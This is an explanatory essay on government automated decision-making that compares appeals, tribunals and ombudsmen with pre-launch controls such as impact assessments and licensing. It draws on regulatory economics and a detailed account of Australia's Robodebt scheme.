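# Shifting AI accountability from after-the-fact review to design-time controls

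## Reviewing decisions afterwards and checking systems beforehand

Automated decision-making is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make or largely determine a decision about a person. Governments use it to calculate benefit rates, grade visa applications and select claims for investigation. The law has traditionally dealt with wrong official decisions through after-the-fact review, which examines a decision already made, through internal review, appeal, complaint or lawsuit. Legislators and regulators increasingly also use design-time controls, which are requirements an organisation must meet before it uses a system, such as an impact assessment, test, audit, legal sign-off or approval. The two approaches differ most in who must start them and how many people a correction reaches.

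An invented case illustrates both approaches. Leah lives in Australia, receives a benefit and works casual shifts. Software at the benefits agency reads wage records from employers and recalculates her payment every fortnight. One of its rules treats a job as continuing until the employer files an end date. Leah's café job ended in March, but the café never filed an end date, so the software keeps counting wages she no longer earns and reduces her payment by $180 a fortnight.

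### Leah's routes after the cut

Leah has to ask before anyone reviews the decision. In its staff instructions, *Request for a Subject Matter Expert (SME) explanation*, Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, forbids officers to record a formal review for anyone who has not applied for one. The agency sets out the steps in *Explanations and formal reviews of a Centrelink decision*. Leah can request an explanation or apply directly for a formal review by an Authorised Review Officer, who looks at the facts, the law and the policy and can change the decision. The agency aims to finish in 49 days but warns of a long queue. If Leah waits more than 13 weeks to apply and wins, she may be paid only from the date of her application. A competent officer will see that the café job ended and restore her rate, but the rule will stay in the software unless somebody reports the problem.

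If the officer upholds the cut, Leah can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024. It carries out merits review, which means it can look at the facts again and replace the decision with the right one. The agency must send the tribunal and Leah a statement of reasons and the relevant documents, and Leah can add new evidence, such as a letter from the café's owner. The tribunal's decision binds both sides. The tribunal can also send the case back to the agency with findings it must apply.

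It is less clear whether the agency must follow the tribunal's reading of the law in other people's cases. Justice Emilios Kyrou, the tribunal's President, describes a dispute over this in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (2026). In 2024, while an appeal was pending, the head of the Department of Social Services declined to apply a tribunal ruling on how to apportion income. The High Court upheld the department's reading in 2026.

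Either side can appeal from the tribunal to the courts, but only on a question of law. In judicial review, a court similarly decides only whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court Justice, describes the English version. The judge asks whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within the power Parliament gave and made a decision within the range of reasonable ones. Judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses or order disclosure of documents. They rely instead on the public body's duty of candour, its obligation to explain the relevant facts fully, including those that hurt its case. A claimant must bring the case promptly, and within three months at the latest. If the claimant wins, the judge will normally cancel the decision and leave the public body to make it again.

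Leah could also complain to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and can usually make recommendations but not orders. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can request information, question officers, inspect documents and enter government premises, powers that Services Australia compares to those of a royal commission. The Ombudsman could use them to examine the software's specification as easily as Leah's file. But the Ombudsman's office states on its *Complaints* page that it cannot overturn a decision or direct an agency to pay compensation, and that it generally declines a complaint if the person can still seek review. The office will probably tell Leah to go back to the review officer, and her deadlines will keep running while she waits for that answer. The Ombudsman can also open an own-initiative investigation, which doesn't require a complaint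 and can start with the software.

### The same system before launch

Long before Leah's payment fell, somebody wrote the rule about end dates. Several people had a chance to stop it.

An agency must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by software at all. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, insists in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that legislation expressly authorise automated decisions. It also asks departments to settle at this stage whether merits review will cover a decision that an official substitutes for the software's. An earlier edition (2025) tells departments to nominate, by title, the person who bears ultimate responsibility. Senate committees scrutinise clauses that authorise automation, which gives outsiders their earliest chance to intervene.

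Officials then turn the statute into a specification, a set of business rules for programmers to code. In *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to tag each rule with the section of the Act behind it. Leah's rule would have been hard to tag, since no section of the hypothetical Act treats an employer's silence as proof that someone has a job. The Ombudsman also suggests letting outside groups check rules where the law is contested, or supply scenarios that test the system's limits. For example, a welfare adviser might have raised the case of a café that never files paperwork.

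The agency had two more chances to catch the error, when it prepared the data and when it tested the system. "Income" may mean different things in two databases, so the agency has to match definitions before it joins them. The Ombudsman also wants agencies to consider giving people a way to dispute facts that come from a third party, which Leah would have used. To test the system, policy staff run cases whose right answers they already know. A case with a missing end date would have exposed the problem with the rule, while a batch of complete records would have passed.

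An impact assessment is a written analysis, done before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how the organisation will reduce that harm. Outsiders can influence the assessment if the agency must consult them, publish it or show it to a regulator. The next step is approval, which in a government agency may mean a senior official's signature. For products, the law may require a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that the product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Outsiders have the most power at this stage when the approver is independent and can refuse.

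The Ombudsman expects the agency to have a plan for mass errors by launch, with options ranging from suspending decisions to waiving debts in bulk. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system runs, and reviews of individual decisions can contribute to it. Leah's successful review is evidence about the rule, provided that someone is counting such results. People outside the agency can scrutinise the system at this stage through complaints, tribunal rulings and ombudsman inquiries.

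Much of this sequence is optional in Australia. The Ombudsman's checklist is expressly not mandatory. In July 2026 the federal government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September an independent MP introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which would create a compulsory framework. New Zealand's Law Commission, which announced a review in April 2026, says that country has no overarching law either.

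### Where automation strains the older model

The fault in Leah's case is a systemic error, a defect in a system's rules, data or model that repeats across many decisions. Suppose the end-date rule underpays 20,000 people, one in fifty of them applies for review, and every applicant wins. Review would correct those 400 decisions but leave the other 19,600 people underpaid. A bad instruction to human staff can do similar damage, but software spreads an error faster and leaves fewer people who might notice it.

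Courts are not well equipped to respond. Sales points out that England's Administrative Court has no formal process for examining together claims that involve the same algorithm. A ruling against one decision also raises the question of what to do about the earlier ones, and judges have tended to avoid remedies they expect to cause chaos.

Australia partly addresses this problem by requiring the President of its tribunal to tell ministers about systemic issues in its caseload. *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* reported that the tax office was automatically taking the refunds of people with alleged family-benefit debts. It apparently did so by a fixed rule, without considering their circumstances or even whether they had already agreed to a repayment plan. Its letters did not mention any way to seek review. Both agencies argued that taking a refund involved no decision that the tribunal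 could review. When one taxpayer challenged this, the tribunal dismissed the application for lack of jurisdiction, as Accountants Daily reported in *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets*.

A member of the tribunal's registry staff had spotted the pattern, in a body that finishes more than 65,000 cases a year. The Administrative Review Council, which advises on federal decision-making, opened an inquiry into the recovery of these debts in November 2025 and was still working on its report in 2026. The mechanism can therefore find a defect that no single appeal could fix, but it depends on cases arriving and on somebody noticing the pattern. A minister or agency must tell the Council within three months what it is doing about a notice, but the notice does not by itself stop anything.

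People also cannot challenge systems they do not know about. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) argue that British government systems get too little public scrutiny both before and after launch, and that those affected often learn of a system only once something has gone wrong. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025. The resulting report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, recommends that agencies list the decisions they automate and name the type of system, "from simple calculators to machine learning". A duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect in Australia on 10 December 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025).

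English law also puts no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, and without them a claimant may struggle to build a case in three months. The Law Commission of England and Wales considers judicial review "not well-suited" to automated decisions, Legal Futures reported in *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. Sales is more hopeful. Well-built software can leave a better record than a human official does, and judges could extend deadlines, hear more expert evidence and, where there are signs of a systemic fault, make the public body explain its system. But the changes to what judges do are only proposals, and a claimant cannot yet count on them.

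How much one appeal can reveal depends on the kind of software. Leah's case involved fixed-rule software, in which people wrote every condition and the same inputs give the same answer. A wrong rule affects everyone who meets its condition, so one well-argued appeal can expose it and one edit can stop the error from recurring. The agency could instead have used machine learning, fitting a statistical model to past cases to predict who under-reports income, and suspended payments based on the model's score. Even a good model would be wrong about some people, so Leah's wrongful suspension would then prove little about the model as a whole. The fault might be a higher error rate for one group, which can stay hidden until the system has produced many decisions.

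A fixed rule can be checked in advance against the statute, but checking a model means measuring its errors, which requires someone to choose which errors count. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes an American model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated black defendants medium or high risk at more than twice the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, no model can meet both standards at once, so passing a check means little unless the developers recorded which standard they chose.

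### Records built for later review

Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability as a remedy, which means designing the whole process, not only the model, to produce the records a later reviewer will need. They take the idea from English administrative law, where a judge mostly examines how an official reached a decision. A reviewer can often examine software in the same way without understanding the model's inner workings, for example by asking whether the developers chose relevant factors.

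They divide the process into four stages. Commissioning records should cover the system's purpose, its suppliers and any impact assessment, including what changed as a result. Model-building records should cover where the data came from, the stand-in measures developers chose, the approaches they dropped and the test results. During decision-making, the organisation logs inputs, outputs, software versions and what staff did. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, which need records of their own. The logs have to capture what actually happened, because daily practice drifts from the manual. In Leah's case, they would show the café's wage record and the missing end date, and the commissioning file might show who had decided that a job with no end date counted as current.

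Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logging overwhelms reviewers and puts the privacy of vulnerable people at risk, so they want records tailored to the likely reviewers and the questions they will ask. They also concede that records are of limited use unless somebody has the power to act on them. Reviewability is a design-time control, but it is useful only if after-the-fact review continues.

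### Adding, weakening and replacing

Talk of a shift from review to prevention often runs together three changes that would leave Leah in very different positions.

Some proposals add design-time controls to existing appeals. For Britain, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose compulsory impact assessments before deployment, along with algorithmic audits that would give judges better information in judicial review. The Australian bill of September 2026 also combines the two, with transparency, human oversight and review rights, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. (Robodebt was an unlawful Australian scheme of automated debt recovery.) Under this approach, Leah keeps every way she had to challenge a decision, and the agency spends time and money on the extra checks.

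Weakening means narrowing the appeal because the controls exist. A statute might require the tribunal to presume that an assessed system calculated correctly, or a judge might defer to an agency that can produce a thick assessment file. Leah could still appeal, but with less chance of winning. An Australian Act of 2026 falls outside this definition because it limits appeals without relying on any check of software. It requires the tribunal to decide certain migration cases on the papers, without an oral hearing.

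Replacing the lawsuit with approval goes further. Under pre-emption, a rule of United States law, a federal requirement or approval blocks claims under state law. If an approved product had injured Leah in the United States, she might have been unable to sue its maker, however strong her evidence.

A government can justify adding early checks by showing that they catch some errors at a reasonable cost. To justify weakening or replacing review, it would also have to show that few errors get past the checks, or that the people affected have another way to get them corrected. Haim (2024) gives grounds for doubt in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that judges see scattered individual errors, while most proposed assessments are static and miss how a system changes as an organisation uses it. He would rely more on agencies continuously checking their own systems,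 but that would leave Leah dependent on the body that cut her payment.

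## What regulatory theory says about when to intervene

Much of the theory about when to intervene comes from the economics of accidents. Economists developed it with factories, drugs and cars in mind rather than benefit agencies, but they studied a similar choice, between setting safety requirements in advance and relying on the threat of lawsuits to make people careful. However, an appeal against a benefit decision differs in important ways from a lawsuit for damages.

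### Why the threat of a lawsuit weakens

According to Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, four considerations determine whether lawsuits or regulation works better. If a firm understands its own dangers better than a regulator does, that favours lawsuits, which leave the choice of precautions to the firm. Regulation is favoured when the firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and when its victims may never sue. Administrative cost favours lawsuits, because they cost nothing until something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful firms as well as careless ones. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this logic, since it leaves ordinary accidents mostly to lawsuits and regulates major hazards to health and the environment.

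A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), states the argument mathematically. A party spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. If an accident would do harm h, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

A party that fears only lawsuits does a different sum. Its victim sues with probability q, and it can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

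x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the two amounts. Unless the victim is certain to sue and the party can pay in full, it will take too little care.

In a hypothetical case, a firm could spend $50,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $2 million accident by ten percentage points. That would reduce expected harm by $200,000, so the precaution is well worth buying. But the firm has only $1 million in assets, and there is a 30% chance that the victim sues, so an accident would cost the firm $300,000 on average. The precaution would therefore save the firm only $30,000, so the firm doesn't buy it.

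A regulator could require precautions directly, but in Shavell's model it cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard requires the care that suits the average risk, which is too much for safe parties and too little for dangerous ones. Regulation alone beats liability alone when parties are unlikely enough to be sued, when they have few enough assets to pay damages, or when they all pose similar risks. Otherwise liability does better, because parties that know they are dangerous take more care.

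Using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. The regulator sets a minimum, and the most dangerous parties go beyond it because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower minimum than it would if nobody could sue, which spares the safer parties some unnecessary expense. However, liability adds nothing if lawsuits are so rare, or assets so small, that no party would exceed the minimum. The minimum is unnecessary if every victim would sue and every party could pay in full.

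Shavell also considers cases where the regulator has general knowledge about a hazard that the parties lack, such as how toxic a common chemical is. If the parties underestimate the danger, the threat of lawsuits will do even less to make them careful, while the regulator can set a standard that reflects what it knows.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour using liability and regulation together, but for a reason that holds even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the whole harm if its care fell short of the court's standard and nothing otherwise, but it learns the standard only after the accident. This uncertainty can lead it to take too little care or too much. Extra care makes accidents less likely, but the firm discounts that benefit because it might escape liability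 anyway. Extra care also improves its odds of meeting the standard, which can tempt it to spend more than the added safety is worth.

Which pull is stronger depends on how unpredictable the court is. Courts have long experience of car accidents, so a driver can guess the standard fairly closely, and taking a little more care may be enough to avoid liability. With a new technology (genetic engineering was the example in 1987), the standard could lie almost anywhere, so a little more care hardly changes the odds in court and the firm will probably do too little. A minimum standard set in advance can correct this. Kolstad and colleagues would also set that minimum lower than if regulation were used alone, which implies that it would be too low if approval replaced liability.

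### Where an agency differs from a factory

This model fits a government agency badly, and most of the differences weaken after-the-fact pressure further. The government can nearly always pay, so its assets (y) hardly matter. The problems are the probability of a suit (q) and how much the agency loses when a challenge succeeds.

An agency that underpays people keeps the money, whereas a factory owner gains nothing from an explosion. If each of the 20,000 people underpaid by the end-date rule loses $180 a fortnight, as Leah does, the agency holds back $3.6 million a fortnight. The 400 people who apply for review and win get back $72,000 of that between them. Review only makes the agency pay them what it already owed, with no penalty, so its budget looks more than $3.5 million a fortnight healthier than if the rule had been right.

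Budget rules can strengthen that temptation. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, draws on Jacob Priergaard's work on how Australian departments find savings. A department that delivers welfare payments but does not set the policy behind them can save money mainly through cheaper service and tougher compliance, and automation appears to offer both.

The model also fits a benefits agency poorly in other ways. Shavell's parties know how much harm they could do, but an agency may know little about how losing $180 affects Leah's ability to pay her rent. His parties can also give up an activity if they cannot meet the standard, whereas an agency cannot stop paying benefits. Nor may it decide how much legal accuracy is worth the cost, because the law entitles each person to the correct amount. The regulator may also be part of the same government as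 the agency.

The model leaves out pressures such as newspapers, embarrassed ministers and elections, which can change an agency's behavior faster than any court can. But these pressures depend on scandal, and thousands of small underpayments can go on for years without causing one. There is still a case for using both methods, but individual appeals will put less pressure on an agency than lawsuits put on a solvent firm. Accountability therefore has to depend more on controls before launch, or on corrections that reach people who never appealed.

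### Rules, patrols and alarms

Controlling a system in advance also means deciding early what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two kinds of legal command. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, a judge supplies the content afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because people must guess what they mean and a judge must work it out each time.

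Frequent use favours a detailed rule over a vague standard. If working out the rule costs $300,000 and applying the standard costs an extra $50 per case (both figures are invented), the rule becomes cheaper after 6,000 cases. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a week passes that point in its first week.

Software complicates the comparison because someone has to define "reasonable" before a computer can apply it. Even if Parliament wrote a standard, someone has to turn it into conditions before launch, and may not realise that they are making something close to law. One such person decided that a job continues until the employer files an end date. An agency using fixed-rule software will therefore always have a rule, and can only choose how carefully to work it out. With machine learning, the agency loses part of the benefit, because it still chooses a cut-off score in advance but never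 writes down conditions that Leah could read and follow.

Kaplow also discusses the usual complaint that rules cover some cases they should not and miss others they should. High volume multiplies those mistakes too, which is a reason to spend more on the rule before launch and to allow exceptions for people it does not fit.

There is an older dispute about whether appeals can keep a mass system accurate. In 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare benefits. The ruling rested on the idea that giving claimants some of the rights they would have in court would make decisions more accurate. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, challenged that idea in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), arguing that few claimants appeal, that those who do are not a fair sample of those with wrong decisions,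 and that hardly anyone appeals a mistake in their own favour. Each ruling also settles only one case and may not change the office's general practice.

Mashaw preferred the kind of quality control a manufacturer might use. Reviewers would redo a sample of all decisions, measure how many were wrong and trace the errors to their causes. He argued that due process might require something like this. Its great advantage over appeals is that a sample includes people who would never complain. But if the reviewers work from the same manual as the software, they will mark Leah's cut as correct. American agencies later set up many quality programmes, but evidence on how well they work has been slow to appear.

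Quality control of this sort happens while a system is running, so it is not a design-time control. It is closer to what political scientists call a police patrol. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the term for oversight in which members of the US Congress look for trouble by examining some of what federal agencies do. The alternative is a fire alarm, where legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when somebody does.

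McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols waste time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, while alarms leave much of the searching to the people affected. Alarms work well for an industry with lawyers and a trade association, and such organised groups will tend to be heard first. Alarms work much less well for Leah, who may not even know that software changed her payment.

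### A worked comparison

An invented example expresses these arguments in dollars. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a week, a defect makes 5% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs somebody $500. The 500 wrong decisions cause $250,000 of harm a week, or $15 million if 60 weeks pass before appeals change the system. A design review before launch would cost $1.8 million, including the cost of launching late. The review pays for itself if it has more than a 12% chance of catching the defect, because 12% of $15 million is $1.8 million.

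If appeals change the system in 5 weeks instead, the defect does only $1.25 million of harm. The review costs more than that, so it would not pay even if it were certain to find the defect. The dividing line is a little over seven weeks, when the harm reaches $1.8 million.

| Weeks until the system changes | Share of losses later repaid | Remaining harm | Chance of catching the defect at which the review breaks even |
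|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | $15 million | 12% |
| 60 | Four-fifths | $3 million | 60% |
| 20 | None | $5 million | 36% |
| 5 | None | $1.25 million | Never pays |

The second row shows that the case for the review depends heavily on what happens to past decisions, and looks weaker if the agency repays most of the losses. But the row probably overstates how much repayment helps, because late repayment doesn't undo an eviction, and losing $500 can do far more than $500 of harm to a person with no savings.

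The calculation also assumes that the system has a defect, which nobody knows before launch. If only one system in four has a defect this serious, the review has to catch 48% of such defects to pay for itself. It is more likely to do so when the system applies a fixed rule than when it uses a machine-learning model, whose faults may not show until it has made many decisions.

Review and appeals are partly substitutes. If the system has the defect and the review has a 40% chance of catching it, $9 million of expected harm remains. Quicker appeals would still be worth having, but each week saved would be worth $150,000 instead of $250,000. A government that can't afford to improve both should ask which is cheaper to improve. In welfare, where few people appeal and corrections spread slowly, the 60-week row is likely to be more realistic than the 5-week row.

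### Who should have to prove the system is safe?

Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, propose "unlawfulness by default" for AI. A company would first assess the risks of its own system. If the system turned out to be high-risk, the company would need a regulator's approval before starting, and would have to show that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suited to its purpose and open to correction. The company would therefore have to justify going ahead, whereas at present a regulator normally has to find a reason to object.

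*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) develops this into a licensing scheme, which might begin with systems that affect more than a million people. The developer's justification, or a summary of it, would be public so that people could later use it to contest decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators have too little money and staff to investigate opaque systems after the damage, and that large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also hurt the people it should protect. When Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users who had come to depend on it were distressed.

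In Shavell's terms, the proposal addresses the regulator's ignorance well, because it makes the party that knows most supply the information. Its weakness is cost, since many systems resemble the 5-week example, and licensing them would cost more than their errors ever could. Delay can also cause losses that never reach a tribunal. If a better system would have paid people correctly, those who wait another year for it lose money.

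Licensing can start small, which is the best reply to the complaint about cost and answers much of it. Malgieri and Pasquale would begin with the most troubling uses and the largest companies and extend the duty only gradually, though they accept that a small company can build a dangerous product. They also want audits, licence renewals and lawsuits to continue, since a company can get a licence and then stop keeping its promises. However, a law that applied only to "AI" might not cover Leah's simple end-date rule.

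Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in public procurement law, proposes controls on government's own use of AI and simpler automation. European law gives people a right to good administration, but they can mostly use it only once an official has made, or is about to make, a decision about them. By then, the agency has chosen the data and the software, and those choices have largely settled the outcome for everybody. Sanchez-Graells would therefore require agencies to get a licence from an independent authority before using each system. An agency's own assessment would not be enough, because both the agency and its supplier have reasons to play down problems. People would gain a right not to be subject to decisions from unlicensed systems, and such decisions could be void.

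The second half of the proposal deals with errors that get through. Once an agency has notice of a possible harm, it would have to suspend the system, put things right for everyone affected without waiting for claims, and tell the licensing authority, which could then check similar systems elsewhere. In Leah's case, one successful review would lead to repayment for all 20,000 people. This is the most direct answer to the low value of q, because it no longer matters that only one person in fifty appeals, provided somebody does and the agency accepts that it has notice.

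That last condition looks like the proposal's weak point. An agency could deny that a single complaint amounts to notice. But if any complaint were enough, a mistaken one could halt correct payments. A sensible version would let the licensing authority decide when the duty applies and let the agency suspend only the faulty rule while payments continued at their earlier rates. Sanchez-Graells accepts that the plan needs new legislation and probably an amendment to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it would take a long time to help anyone.

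### Carney's doubts about acting early

Carney agrees that individual appeals are too rare to rely on (he puts the share of Robodebt debts that reached merits review at one in 2,000), but the politics of welfare make him sceptical of most front-end protections there. The government decides to introduce a system and then dominates the public story about why it is needed. If a measure promises large savings, ministers will not announce it before the budget, so nobody outside government can comment while the main choices are still open. Later consultation tends to ratify the decision. Carney thinks that even co-design, in which future users help to shape a system, does little unless those users can decide whether to automate at all.

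This is a serious objection to consultation, but a weaker one to advance control in general. Carney himself says that public hearings before an independent body, with approval required before going ahead, would probably protect people well enough, though he doubts that any government would accept the cost and delay. Governments can also frustrate appeals, and he describes how officials gamed the review process during Robodebt. Governments' power is therefore a reason to make checks independent, whether they come early or late. It also casts some doubt on a licensing authority that ministers appoint and fund.

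His more practical suggestion is to launch large measures as trials, which officials must be willing to change in response to user feedback. The finance department would have to accept in advance that the savings might shrink. That agreement would be hard to get, but ministers wouldn't have to reveal their budget early.

Carney also criticizes sorting systems into tiers by risk, with stricter checks for the higher tiers. He cites the Australian dispute over apportioning income. Software misapplied the law on earnings that straddled two payment fortnights and produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Each fortnight's error was usually small, so an assessor might well have put the system in a low tier.

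An assessor could avoid that mistake by looking at the total loss. For example, an error of $6 a fortnight that affects 100,000 people for three years adds up to nearly $47 million, which no sensible scheme would call low-risk. But the total doesn't answer Carney's further objection that someone has to decide which losses matter, and people on low incomes may suffer more from being accused of owing the state money than a well-paid official would expect. He would drop risk tiers for welfare and have a regulator with enforcement powers look at the kinds of harm people suffer, including lost time, lost control and damage to reputation. Treating every system alike would waste some effort on trivial ones, though the waste may be modest in welfare, where most systems handle very large numbers of cases. The argument is harder to extend to the rest of government.

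### Harms that appear only in use

A different objection would apply even to an honest, independent and well-funded reviewer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that no advance assessment, however sophisticated, can reliably foresee harms that emerge only when people use a system in the real world. Some models keep learning, their data changes, and they behave differently in new settings. Nobody can put a sound probability on such harms. Tran is mainly concerned with AI that operates across borders, and concludes that researchers have neglected compensation and responsibility after harm occurs.

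This is largely right for machine learning, so governments should be wary of treating approval as proof of safety. It applies less to fixed rules such as the one in Leah's case, whose flaw a single test could have exposed. Even with machine learning, a reviewer can check beforehand whether the training data leaves out a group of people or whether the score measures what the agency says it does.

A trial can reveal some of the rest with less harm. In the worked example, a trial limited to 500 decisions a week would produce 25 wrong decisions and $12,500 of harm a week, or $125,000 over ten weeks. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, apply the same idea. A trial can still miss a fault that appears only after years or at full scale.

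A design-time control can also prepare for faults that nobody foresees. Sanchez-Graells would license a system only if the agency can switch it off and keeps adequate records of what the system did and to whom. In the worked example, these conditions would save $10 million if they cut the time to correction from 60 weeks to 20, even though the review never found the defect.

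## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop the system

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's program, from 2015 to 2019, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The program raised hundreds of thousands of debts using a calculation that had no basis in law. Government lawyers had warned of this before the program began, and tribunal members began ruling against the calculation in 2016, but officials kept using it until November 2019. Either design-time controls or after-the-fact review could therefore have stopped the error.

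The Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) paid benefits and ran the program, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation.

### How averaging created a debt

The law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight, which recipients reported. The tax office held the total that an employer had paid a person over the year. Robodebt's software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

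Suppose a student on a benefit earns $2,600 in each of two fortnights and nothing in the other 24, and reports all of it correctly. The software spreads her $5,200 evenly across the year, at $200 a fortnight, so she appears to have left $200 unreported in each of the 24 fortnights when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight (an invented rate), she seems to owe $50 for each of those fortnights, or $1,200. According to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the department also assumed that an overpayment was the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee". The fee would bring her debt to $1,320.

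The system applied fixed rules and used no machine learning. Its arithmetic was accurate for people who earned a steady wage all year but could be badly wrong for anyone whose hours varied.

The program also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Previously, a compliance officer looked at the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the recipient got a letter asking for an explanation, and if they didn't give a satisfactory one, the department raised the debt. It could then deduct money from later benefits, take tax refunds or send in debt collectors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the program went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left five years earlier.

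Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, argued in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) that the government had to prove a debt existed and could not lawfully shift that burden to the recipient.

Taking officers out of the process also removed the limit on its volume. Carney puts the total at 794,000 debts, or about 3,500 a week over the life of the program. That is roughly nine times Human Services' earlier rate, usually given as about 20,000 a year. Given Carney's total, the usual figure of 20,000 debts a week under the program can only describe a peak, and it probably counts letters.

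### Warnings before the launch

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later reconstructed the launch from emails, drafts and testimony. It found that people inside government had identified the problem at several points.

General guidance on automated decisions had existed since 2004, when the Administrative Review Council published a report setting out the values such decisions should respect: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. The government stopped funding the Council in the 2015–16 budget, the same budget that introduced Robodebt.

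A more specific protocol from the same year, on matching benefit records with tax data, required staff to review discrepancies by hand and destroy data they no longer needed. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, Human Services did neither. It kept old matches and built the program on a plan to "clean up" 860,000 of them.

In June 2014, officials at Human Services wrote that legislation was no barrier, because a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. They were not lawyers, and they had misread the section, which allows averaging only in particular circumstances. In October they described the idea to Social Services, where officials asked their own lawyers. The lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". That wording is cautious, but a former Social Services director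 told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white", SBS reported.

Human Services also had evidence that the method did not work. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases. A design-time control is meant to require this kind of test, but nothing obliged anyone to act on the result.

In January 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. A manager at Human Services responded by deleting the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft brief for ministers. The version that the Minister for Social Services signed on 20 February mentioned the need for legislation but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging, stated that no legislation was required and promised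 "no change to how income is assessed". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

Cabinet had a legal check, a checklist item on whether a proposal required legislation. The Royal Commission found that people took a "no" to mean that lawyers had reviewed and cleared the proposal. But the only relevant legal advice indicated that legislation was needed, and the rules did not require anyone to attach it.

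The commission concluded that the manager had set out to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Social Services officials who were helping to prepare the proposal. It did not refer him for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Human Services had a further warning in May and June 2015, when it tried out the process on 2,600 people and about 60% did not respond. Because the program treated silence as grounds for a debt, a large share of its debts would be based on averages alone. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The program started on 1 July 2015, with staff doing much of the work, and the online system followed a year later.

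### Rulings that stayed private

People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced. At its first tier, a member heard the recipient in private, usually without anyone from the department, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a fresh review at the second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published the result.

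Kyrou counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of income or of a debt. Some held that the debts were unlawful, while others found only that the department had not shown its figures to be accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances of about 114 other cases, so members questioned the method in roughly four out of five of the combined decisions.

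On 8 March 2017, Carney made one of the most important rulings. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submission left two of the questions unanswered. He ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

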